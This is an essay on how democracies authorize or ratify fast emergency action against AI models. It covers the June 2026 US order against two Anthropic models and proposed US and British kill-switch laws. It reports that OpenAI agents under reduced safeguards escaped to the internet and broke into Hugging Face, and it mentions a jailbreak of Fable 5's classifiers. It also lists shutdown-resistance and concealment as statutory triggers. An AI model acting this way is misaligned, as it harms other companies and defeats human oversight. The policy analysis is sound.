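# Pre-authorization and after-the-fact ratification of emergency action on AI

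## Why fast decisions strain democratic authority

Emergency action on AI is action that a government takes within hours or days to stop or restrict an AI system it considers dangerous. The target will usually be a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Legislatures rarely work that fast, so a minister, a president or an agency acts instead. Two procedures can link such an act to the people it binds. In pre-authorization, a legislature, a treaty or the public permits the action before the event that calls for it. In ratification, a body that could have authorized the act beforehand approves it afterwards. Both procedures are much older than AI. They became a current issue for AI in June 2026, when the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to cut off foreign users from two models and the company, unable to sort its users by nationality,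 withdrew both from everyone.

Ordinary decisions gain authority from the steps that lead up to them. Legislators debate a bill in public and vote on it, the government publishes its reasons, and people who stand to lose can object while an objection might still change the result. American agencies follow a smaller version of this process, called notice and comment, in which they publish a draft rule and hear from the public before the rule binds anyone. These steps take time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complains that Congress can take several years to act while AI changes beyond recognition. But he also grants that lawmaking is often slow for good reasons, because governments hold grave powers and should not use them hastily.

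### Legitimacy, legality and popularity

Legitimacy is the right of a body to make a decision that others must accept, though people also use the word in other senses. *Legitimacy and the Constitution*, by the legal scholar Richard Fallon (2005), distinguishes legal, sociological and moral legitimacy, which are roughly whether an act is lawful, whether people accept it, and whether the body behind it has the right to decide. The sociologist Max Weber relied on acceptance alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), he held that a regime is legitimate if its people believe it is.

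An emergency action on AI can have a legal basis without clear standards, or public support without legal authority. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) found a plausible legal basis for the June order in export-control law but still called the letter standardless. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) cites a poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused, but that support would not give an official the authority to order a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders also lacked authority when he declared AI a national emergency in December 2026. As *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) pointed out, only a president can do that.

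Philosophers disagree about where the right to decide comes from. Some base it mainly on procedure, so in their view a fast decision loses some authority with every step it skips. Others base it at least partly on results. Joseph Raz, for example, held that an authority is justified when people who follow its directives act better, by the reasons they already have, than they would by working things out alone. An expert agency that stops a dangerous model within the hour might pass Raz's test without a vote. But somebody has to know the agency is right, and debate and objection are among the ways of finding out, so even people who care only about outcomes have reason to worry when a decision skips those steps.

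### What may have to happen in days

Suspending a model is the mildest of the fast measures. The developer blocks access but keeps the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model. A government might also need to halt a training run, the long computation that produces a new model, if early tests turn up something alarming. Closing a data center is more drastic. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) gives two reasons to do it: an AI system running there has gone rogue, or an attacker is using one for a large cyberattack. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) ranks cutting the electricity last of six steps because it is the costliest and least precise response, and concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the United States could do it both quickly and legally.

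*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 that gives some idea of how fast AI emergencies can move. About 1,200 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own) were being tested with reduced safeguards when they found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. Seven hundred of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. No parliament could have debated a response in that time, although none needed to, because a private firm's defenses were enough.

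Much depends on whether a measure is reversible, meaning that the government can largely undo its effects. Suspending access to a model is reversible if the developer keeps the weights. Ordering the developer to destroy every copy of the weights would be irreversible. Customers who built their business on a suspended model never recover the lost weeks, but they are better off than if the model no longer existed.

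Waiting can also have irreversible consequences. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no order can recall the copies. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* similarly argues that a rogue system is fairly simple to shut down while it stays inside data centers, but much harder once it has spread to personal computers. The case for acting first and debating later is therefore strongest when officials can reverse a halt but not the harm it is meant to prevent.

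Much of AI policy has no such deadline. Legislators can, and must, take their time deciding what developers must publish, who audits them and how a regulator should define a frontier model. Charlie Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that a government cannot realistically build the expertise for complex regulation in days or even months. A single crisis can require an urgent decision about whether a model stays online tonight while also raising the slower question of the terms on which such models may operate at all. An official who uses the urgent decision as cover for settling the slower question exercises more power than the emergency requires.

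### How much of the urgency is real

One view holds that AI emergencies will leave no time for a vote. In *Radical Optionality* (2026), Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock hope and even expect that governments will never need a dramatic response at short notice, but they argue that nobody can rule it out because the technology moves quickly and unpredictably. They add that institutions have a poor record with exponential trends and tend to notice them too late. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), a report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues for the research organization RAND, warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. If that happens, the situation will have changed before a legislature can vote on it the following week.

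The opposing view is that officials claim urgency far more often than they face it. The Harvard theorist Elaine Scarry told David Johnson of *Boston Review* that governments often falsely claim there is no time to deliberate, and that people, seduced by this claim, have given up their part in governing. *Emergency Claims and Democratic Action* (2015) treats an emergency as a claim that particular people make to particular audiences, who may accept, ignore or reject it. Those audiences can be nervous, and *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) describes how outages in email, air travel and banking fed worries about AI that autumn, although the Trump administration insists that the incidents were not linked.

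A danger can also be grave without being urgent. Mittiga, writing about climate policy, knows of no credible scholar who disputes that emergency powers are dangerous and justified only by extreme urgency and necessity. Scholars disagree about whether climate change meets that standard, and the same question is open for much of what people fear from AI.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that emergency declarations and executive orders bypass the processes that keep limits on liberty accountable. They also argue that rivals match the best models within months, so restricting a model gains little time, and governments that rely on restriction will keep needing more of it. They would rather build resilience, meaning the capacity to withstand and recover from attacks,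 whoever launches them.

This is a good argument against restricting access to a capability for years. It is weaker against a two-week halt while hospitals patch their software, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that restricting access might help in the short run. Neither side has an agreed measure of urgency to rely on. Somani and colleagues found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response.

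Even when the danger is real, much of the time pressure may also come from the government's failure to act in earlier years. Just Security reported in June 2026 that bills on frontier AI had repeatedly stalled in congressional committees, and that the California and New York laws did not let regulators halt a model. When the government then decided it had to stop one, Bullock writes, it was apparently caught by surprise and had to scramble.

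### One halt, two devices

Suppose a national testing institute finds on a Sunday night that a popular model will help anyone break into hospital networks. On Monday morning, the technology minister orders the developer to suspend access.

In one version of the story, parliament passed a law last year that lets the minister suspend a model for up to fourteen days once the institute certifies in writing that the model gives this kind of help. This is a triggered power, which an official can use only after a condition set in advance is met. A law that merely allowed the minister to "protect digital services" would be a standing delegation, a statute that gives an official continuing power to act on broad grounds without naming a particular event. The fourteen-day limit is a sunset, a date on which a power or measure ends unless someone renews it. Several countries could make a similar arrangement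 through a conditional treaty, whose heavier duties begin only when a stated condition is met.

In the other version, no such law exists. The minister gives the order anyway and asks parliament to vote on it the following week. If parliament approves the order, that is ratification. (Treaty ratification, by which a country joins a treaty, is a separate matter.) Parliament might also pass an act of indemnity, a law that frees officials from legal liability for unlawful acts already done. It could instead vote to end the halt. Ending an emergency or an emergency measure by a vote of the legislature is called legislative termination, and last year's law could have allowed for it too. A more cautious minister might have waited until Thursday for fast-track legislation, a law that parliament passes in days by shortening or skipping the usual stages.

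In either version, the developer can seek judicial review, in which a court examines whether the halt was lawful. There may later be a public inquiry, an official investigation that reports findings but cannot annul the halt. Neither counts as ratification, because neither a court nor an inquiry could have authorized the halt.

The argument for last year's law is that a public can commit itself in advance, while it is calm. Nobody in parliament was frightened, no company had yet been accused, and members could negotiate over the fourteen days. In reply to the claim that there is no time to think, Scarry says people can do the thinking early and build it into laws and procedures, which then let them act very quickly. She compares this to surgery, where a team can improvise one step if it has to because it has rehearsed the other nine.

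But last year's parliament had to imagine the danger it was voting on. A narrow law may not cover the emergency that occurs. Winter and Bullock give the example of SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed. It would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had apparently spent under $6 million on the final training run for the base of a leading model. A broad law may permit things that no member had in mind, which makes it hard to say what the public agreed to. Perhaps, too, nobody thought much about the law. The legal scholar Paul Kahn, in *Democracy Won't Help*, a reply to Scarry, observes that no court can command Congress to exercise its responsibilities or make the people deliberate.

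Approval afterwards, by contrast, lets the public judge better because the facts are known by then. On Monday the minister has one report from one institute. By the following week other engineers have reproduced the flaw or failed to, and the developer has given its side. Members then vote on an actual order whose consequences are known. A week may not be enough, though. Three days after the June order, Rozenshtein still described the facts as murky.

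After-the-fact ratification may be a weak check because parliament votes when the halt has already happened. A member who votes no will have to answer for the next attack on a hospital, while a member who votes yes risks very little. The minister seeking approval also holds most of the evidence. If no hospital is attacked that week, parliament cannot easily tell whether the minister prevented an attack or none was coming.

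### Six questions to ask of any case

Real emergencies are messier than this one, and the labels that governments put on their powers can mislead. Six questions get behind the labels. The answers for the invented halt look like this:

| Question | Parliament passed a law last year | Parliament votes next week |
|---|---|---|
| Who authorized the act? | Parliament, in advance | Nobody, until the vote |
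| On what trigger? | The institute's written certificate | The minister's own judgment |
| With what scope? | Access to a model that meets the test | Whatever the order covers |
| For how long? | Fourteen days at most | Until the vote, if the minister keeps to the date |
| Who could stop it, and how soon? | A court, once the developer sues; parliament, if the law allows a vote | A court, once the developer sues; parliament, next week |
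| Could anyone undo it? | Yes, the developer keeps the weights | Yes, for the same reason |

Writers on AI shutdowns have raised parts of this list. Klaassen and Frazier criticize lawmakers for wanting kill switches without making clear who can use them, what they shut off or when their use is justified. A proposal in War on the Rocks would have Congress write a narrow emergency power with written findings, strict time limits and judicial review, under which orders lapse if the government misses its deadlines. Perez also addresses how a stopped system gets permission to restart, which most drafters neglect.

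The last row of the table affects all the others. Because the developer still has the weights, a no vote next week puts the model back online. If the minister had ordered the developer to destroy every copy on Monday, parliament could still condemn the order, and the minister might lose office over it, but the vote could not restore the model. The public can reject an irreversible measure like this only before it is carried out.

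## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

The US Commerce Department based its June 2026 order on standing authority delegated by a 2018 export statute. Congress had passed no law for suspending AI models and never voted on the suspension afterwards, so the order fits neither version of the hypothetical halt.

### From the letter to the return of access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the two share one underlying model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around those safeguards (a "jailbreak"),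 and the government learned of it. Citing Politico, Bove (2026) wrote in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Amodei resisted requests to pull Fable voluntarily.

The letter arrived on Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. The restrictions would last "until further notice." Lutnick did not explain why they were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report.

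The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not screen foreigners out, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, lost access while it was still testing the models, as The Next Web reported in *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

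Negotiations began at once, and by Monday, June 15, Anthropic's technical staff were meeting officials at the Commerce Department. On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, having decided that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 without a license, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). The partners were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline until Lutnick withdrew the June 12 controls on June 30, and public access resumed on July 1.

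By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, though it also flags more harmless coding requests. In a private negotiation, the company had promised the government earlier access to powerful models, prompt warning of serious jailbreaks and computing power for official testing, commitments that Congress had never debated. DW reported that Lutnick linked the end of the controls to what Anthropic had agreed to do.

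### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, gave the fullest public defense of the order. By his account, as relayed by Rozenshtein, a partner that both sides trusted had shown that the jailbreak could make Fable work as a cyber weapon. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly issued the export order as a last resort. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call," as S&P Global (2026) reported. Anthropic's own claims partly support the government's concern. The company describes Mythos 5 as better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and only the safeguards kept the public from having the same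 abilities through Fable 5, so officials had reason to take a flaw in those safeguards seriously before anyone had measured it.

Anthropic considered the jailbreak trivial. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. The technique had revealed a few minor vulnerabilities, all previously known, and other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic argued that recalling models on such grounds across the industry would essentially stop new frontier releases. Its later tests supported its view of the jailbreak. Several weaker models identified the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

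Anthropic was judging its own product, but it named the models it had compared. Twelve days after the order, the government had still not publicly explained its concern. Kessler told the committee that technical assessment was the responsibility of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's testing body. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Sacks could still be right, because strong safeguards can have one serious gap, but outsiders cannot tell without seeing the government's evaluation.

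The secrecy also allowed suspicion about the government's motive. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier that year, after the company refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Allies of the administration denied any connection between the order and the earlier dispute, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026).

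### How a private letter becomes binding

Congress adopted its first comprehensive peacetime export controls in 1949. For decades it passed them as temporary laws, and whenever one lapsed, presidents kept the regulations in force with emergency orders. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 made the power permanent, as Millett (2022) recounts in *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce*, a ruling by the federal appeals court in Washington. Congress no longer had to vote periodically to renew the power.

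Kessler's agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), runs the system through published regulations. It can also send a company an "is informed" letter, a private notice that the company now needs a license for some transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without a draft rule or public comment. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, BIS has used these letters fairly regularly to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but none was nearly as broad as the June order.

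Lutnick cited two provisions, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. One is a section of the U.S. Code that lets the secretary place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. It expressly mentions "informing a person" that a license is required. But it covers only technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include public notice and comment. Officials must also consider whether other countries are developing the same technology and whether controls would work.

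The other provision, a BIS regulation on military intelligence, allows a letter when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Iran. Lutnick's order also applied to Canadians. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the choice of provision odd and points out that Lutnick never identified the military-intelligence uses he had in mind.

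On June 18, four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, including whether he had gone through the interagency and public process (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026, from the office of Rep. Liccardo). At the July hearing, Kessler said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was required. He was comparing "is informed" letters with license applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments review. That comparison does not settle whether anyone had properly identified the models as an emerging technology.

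### Whether using a model is an export

When a programmer in Toronto uses Fable 5, the weights stay on a server and the programmer receives only the model's answers. Export law also covers some disclosures inside the United States. An engineer in Ohio who gives controlled technology to a foreign colleague makes a "deemed export" to that colleague's home country, but the engineer has to release the technology itself. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access does not count as release, and its advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 did not treat remote use of cloud software as an export. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export law to remote use.

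Commerce could answer that a developer with access to a model can take it through distillation, which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training the developer's own model on the replies. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters by comparing models to ordinary software. An expert can laboriously work back from a finished program to the code its programmers wrote, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the finished program as a deemed export.

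Rozenshtein suggests another theory, that a dangerous answer from a model might itself be controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of those items are tools for cyberattacks. This theory would justify blocking dangerous answers, but it would justify blocking every answer only if Anthropic's filters could not separate the dangerous ones from the rest, which the two sides disputed. Lutnick's letter, however, named the models, not their outputs.

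### What a court could have reviewed

People who object to a federal agency's decision normally sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge ask whether the agency read the law correctly and had adequate reasons. For export controls, the U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure* (2024) exempts the functions that officials exercise under the 2018 Act from that judicial review and from the usual rulemaking steps. The U.S. Code's *Administrative procedure and judicial review* shows that an earlier export statute contained a similar exemption but also declared that Congress wanted public comment on new controls where practicable. Congress left that declaration out of the 2018 exemption.

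Challengers can still bring constitutional claims or a narrow kind of suit alleging that an agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its powers. In the FedEx case, Millett held that a challenger bringing an *ultra vires* suit must show that the agency openly exceeded a limit set by Congress. An ordinary legal error is not enough, and the court likened these suits to a "Hail Mary pass." Eleven days later, Katsas (2022), in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Gina Raimondo*, applied the test to a Chinese textile company that Commerce had blacklisted over forced labor. The Act's passage on the blacklist does not mention human rights, but the court found the authority in a catch-all clause that permits "any other action as is necessary" to carry out the Act. It also gave the agency further deference because the subject was foreign affairs.

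This precedent would have weakened some of the best arguments against the June order. The order's most obvious defect is that it banned all foreigners, while the regulation concerned only certain countries' spies. But Katsas doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever support an *ultra vires* claim. The opinion also gave no weight to a pending bill that would have granted the supposedly missing power, so the Remote Access Security Act would probably not have helped a challenger much.

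The statute itself offered stronger grounds. It limits interim controls to technologies that have been through the identification process. It also forbids the secretary to use those controls on anything protected by a separate law that exempts "informational materials," a category that arguably includes an AI model and its answers. Either restriction might count as a limit set by Congress.

One customer, Legion LegalTech, challenged the order in court. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, depended on Anthropic's models, and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. It sued on June 23, asking the court to cancel the order, and said it would also seek an injunction. Legion argued that ground lost during a suspension "cannot be regained after the fact." Its claims rested on the export statute, the emergency economic powers statute and the Administrative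 Procedure Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The controls ended a week later, Legion dropped the suit, and no court ruled on its claims. Legion's lawyer Diana Shutzer said in a comment published by its law firm, Spencer Fane (2026), that the case had always been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process."

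A government can lift a short, reversible halt before a judge reaches the merits, so courts are least likely to examine the measures that do the least lasting harm. Congress was hardly better placed to review the June controls, which lasted 18 days, because the statute requires a report to its committees only every 180 days.

### Can a vote in 2018 authorize an order in 2026?

The case that Congress authorized the order in advance is stronger than it first looks. Legislators cannot list technologies that nobody has invented, so Congress wrote "emerging" to let officials act on things it had not foreseen. It also mentioned private letters in the text and removed ordinary judicial review. If members dislike the result, they can amend the law. On this view, Lutnick carried out an instruction that elected representatives had given calmly, years before anyone had a grievance against Anthropic.

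Bullock objects that nobody designed these powers for anything like frontier AI and that they gave the company no due process. Rozenshtein thinks Congress must set standards and a defined process if the federal government is going to switch models on and off. The Harvard essay argues more narrowly that even under a generous reading of "technology", access does not count as release.

The defense that the statute is broadly worded works for "emerging technology" but much less well for "export." Congress left the list of technologies open but required a public process for adding to it, and an official who relies on the open wording while skipping that process has only part of the authority Congress gave. BIS had told companies for years that remote use was not an "export," and in January 2026 the House voted to change the law. A court may disregard a later bill when it interprets an older statute,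 but the bill is still good evidence of what representatives believed they had authorized, which matters to legitimacy even where it has no legal force. Courts also sometimes refuse to stretch old wording, as the Supreme Court did with tariffs under the emergency economic powers law.

An order limited to the listed intelligence services would have had a much stronger mandate, but it might have been useless, since a company that cannot tell which of its users are foreign also cannot pick out the spies. This is the best argument for the breadth of Lutnick's order, but he never made it in public, and it would apply equally to every other capable model on the market.

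Before the June order relied on export law, the Biden administration had also regulated AI under a law written for something else. It used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in the interest of national defense, to make developers report safety test results to the Commerce Department. This was a much smaller step than withdrawing a product. Trump discarded the scheme when he returned to office, as Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts.

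Amodei had proposed an alternative two days before the letter arrived. His June essay called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties and for a government agency with the power to block or pull models that pose unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators inspect aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. He also wanted safeguards against political favoritism and arbitrary decisions. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of seeking rules that lock in its dominance. The AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed Amodei's "fear mongering" for the June order. Amodei was asking for a power that Congress would create specifically for AI, as bills such as the AI Kill Switch Act would do.

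### A voluntary framework with export controls behind it

The government had already outlined a gentler procedure. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to frontier models for up to 30 days before release. Trump had rejected an earlier draft, which allowed 90 days, as a threat to innovation. The Brennan Center observed that the order left unclear what would happen if officials and a developer still disagreed after 30 days. Because participation is voluntary, the developer could apparently release the model anyway.

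After June 12, developers had a strong reason to cooperate with the government before releasing a model. On the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5, OpenAI announced that it was releasing its next model, GPT-5.6, first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It did so at the government's request, without a letter or license, and called the arrangement a "short-term step." At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could compel the next laboratory to come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they did not follow the path in the executive order.

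*The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, treats the result as licensing in practice, although the executive order disclaims any licensing requirement. Congress has not voted on such a system. The public cannot judge its terms either, because as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

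## Shutdown powers written for AI in advance

In the summer of 2026, legislators in the United States and Britain drafted emergency powers specifically for AI. The Commerce Department had stretched an export statute in June, which an official would not have to do with such a law in place. The European Union had adopted such a law two years earlier. Each text lets an official stop an AI system if a specified condition is met, and most of the difficulty is in writing that condition.

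### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917) in the U.S. Congress on July 23, 2026. The draft on Lieu's website, dated July 13, covers AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, at US cloud prices. It applies to companies that offer such a system to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year.

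California's SB 1047 had used the same $100 million threshold, which soon looked dated after DeepSeek's cheap training run. Under Lieu's draft, the Secretary of Homeland Security would update both definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards. This would keep the thresholds current, but it would also let the official who holds the emergency power decide which companies it covers.

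Covered companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a system from answering, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. The Secretary could order such steps after determining that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something that its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
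- It conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend (a "loss-of-control scenario"), for example by disobeying instructions in a high-stakes setting or gaining unauthorized access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing." Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system in a controlled environment to find its weaknesses.

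Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must warn users where it can and preserve the model's weights, which keeps the measure reversible. Defying an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

A company that objects has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. The Secretary then has five days to answer, and failure to answer counts as a refusal. The company can also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The draft sets no deadline for the court and no standard for judging the order.

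Congress would receive a report on the incident, the order and the company, but the draft sets no deadline for it. The draft also sets no end date for an order, does not provide for a vote on one, and does not explain what a company must do to get its system back online. Lieu and Moran would have Congress name AI systems and list events in advance, which the 2018 export statute did not do. But an order could still run "until further notice," as Lutnick's did.

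### Testing the trigger on two real incidents

When Lieu and Moran announced the bill, they pointed to the OpenAI incident of July 2026 and the government's action against Anthropic in June, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*. The draft probably would not have applied to either.

The attack on Hugging Face began in an internal test of hacking skills. Tom's Hardware reported in *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* that two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, were looking for the answers to a benchmark. Because the draft bill excludes testing, Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power.

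One could reasonably reply that red-teaming has to take place in a controlled environment, and that nobody controlled the environment once the models had reached the internet. The escape might then be exempt, while the attack on Hugging Face would count. But the draft does not define "other structured testing," so OpenAI could argue that the whole episode was one test that went badly.

The revenue threshold creates a second problem. OpenAI was not offering the unreleased model to anyone, and GPT-5.6, which it had begun releasing in June 2026, earned nothing in 2025. If "such technology" means a particular model, the power would not cover any new model until the calendar year after its release at the earliest. A court might instead read the phrase to mean all of a company's large models together, which would put OpenAI over the threshold. The Secretary could also settle the phrase's meaning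 by rule, but not in the middle of an emergency.

It is also unclear whether the models were pursuing an unintended goal. OpenAI wanted them to do well on the benchmark, but not by breaking into another company. The draft's definition refers only to goals, though its examples, which include disobeying instructions and altering safety restrictions, suggest that using unauthorized means would be enough to meet it.

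The dates help explain these gaps. *Just before Hugging Face breach, AI kill switch bill was introduced* (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026) pointed out that the July 13 draft came before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16 and before OpenAI identified its models' part in it on July 21. Lieu and Moran later cited the incident as an example of what the bill was for.

The flaw behind the June order is a clearer case. A jailbroken model does what its user asks, without resisting shutdown, hiding anything from its monitors or pursuing a goal of its own. Only the draft's item on deaths and damage could apply, and only after someone had carried out a devastating attack. The draft would not stop a Commerce Secretary with the same worry from sending another export-control letter.

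### False alarms and missed alarms

A trigger can fail through a false alarm, which allows a halt when there is no real danger, or a missed alarm, which forbids one when there is. Lieu's draft is open to both errors. It would not allow a halt over the June flaw, however serious that flaw was. Yet a coding agent that ignored one instruction while working on a hospital's software might count as a loss-of-control scenario even if nothing broke. The Secretary would then have the power to act against the agent, though any order would have to be proportionate.

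Allowing a shutdown only after harm has occurred is the surest way to avoid false alarms, because investigators can count deaths and estimate damage, while nobody has a dependable method for establishing that a model concealed an "intention." A trigger based on harm works tolerably well for dangers that recur, since the government can prevent the second attack on a hospital after seeing the first. It is useless against a single catastrophe or a system that has already copied itself beyond anyone's reach.

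Drafters cannot avoid both errors, as a simple example shows. Suppose that halting a model does 1 unit of harm to society, that the attack it might enable would do 100, and that the halt would certainly prevent the attack. Halting is then worthwhile whenever the chance of an attack is above 1 percent. But if officials halt every model with a 2 percent chance, about 98 of every 100 halts will have prevented nothing. The policy would be sound, but the public would see a long run of apparent mistakes. Making halts short and reversible reduces the harm they do, which justifies acting on weaker evidence. Weaker evidence also leads to more false alarms, so the government has more reason to explain its evidence each time.

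The testing exclusion has a sensible purpose. Developers run tests to find out how a model misbehaves, and if every failure in a laboratory allowed the government to shut the model down, they would have a reason to test less or record less of what they found. A narrower exclusion could protect testing without exempting the July incident by covering only behavior that stays inside the test environment. A model would lose the exclusion once it broke into another company's computers.

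### Britain's "last-resort" clause

The Labour MP Alex Sobel took a different approach in *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), or NC12, an amendment to the British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven other MPs signed it, including Labour, Conservative, Plaid Cymru and independent members. It would let ministers make regulations giving the Secretary of State the power to shut down data centers or the AI systems running in them. Parliament would be allowing ministers to create the power, but they might never do so.

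To use the power, the Secretary of State must have reasonable grounds to believe three things: that a relevant network or information system has been compromised, that the use of an AI system caused or contributed to the compromise, and that the compromise poses a "catastrophic risk." A catastrophic risk is a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or defense, or severe and large-scale harm to human life.

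So something must already have gone wrong, but the catastrophe can still be ahead. If an AI system had broken into one hospital's network and was likely to reach the rest, a British minister could act, while an American official applying only the harm test might have to wait. But the clause is narrower than Sobel's account of it. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he told MPs on June 2 that the government could use the switch where there was "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong," and that it would cover the development of superintelligent AI. Under the clause, evidence about the future is not enough without an existing compromise. Superintelligent AI appears only in a list of subjects for six-monthly reports to Parliament.

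The June flaw would not have met this test, because nobody had shown that an attacker had used it to compromise anything. The July incident would probably have failed too, unless the models had broken into a system that British law protects. The clause applies only to AI that is available to a substantial number of people in Britain or to providers of essential services, so it does not cover a model still in the laboratory.

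Within seven days of a shutdown, the Secretary of State would have to give Parliament a report with reasons and take all reasonable steps to arrange a debate in each House. Neither House would have to vote, so the debate could embarrass the minister but would not ratify the shutdown. The clause also sets no end date for a shutdown. Unlike Lieu and Moran, Sobel addressed restarting. A data center could resume only after reporting on the incident and taking measures to prevent another.

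The court protection is generous but limited. The High Court could confirm, change or cancel requirements and could award compensation, which Lieu's draft does not offer. But the right to apply arises only when officials step in themselves, for instance by closing premises because they suspect an operator of breaking the rules. A company that obeyed the original order would have to rely on ordinary judicial review, and customers who lost business would have no claim under the clause.

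MPs debated NC12 with a large group of other amendments on June 16, four days after the US order against Anthropic. The Labour MP Chi Onwurah cited that order as evidence that a foreign government could suddenly cut off technology Britain depends on, according to Westminster Brief's record of the debate, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). *Remaining Stages* (2026), by Valerie Vaz MP, records that the Commons voted on three amendments that day and rejected all of them. NC12 was not one of the three, so the Commons sent the Bill to the Lords without having voted on a kill switch.

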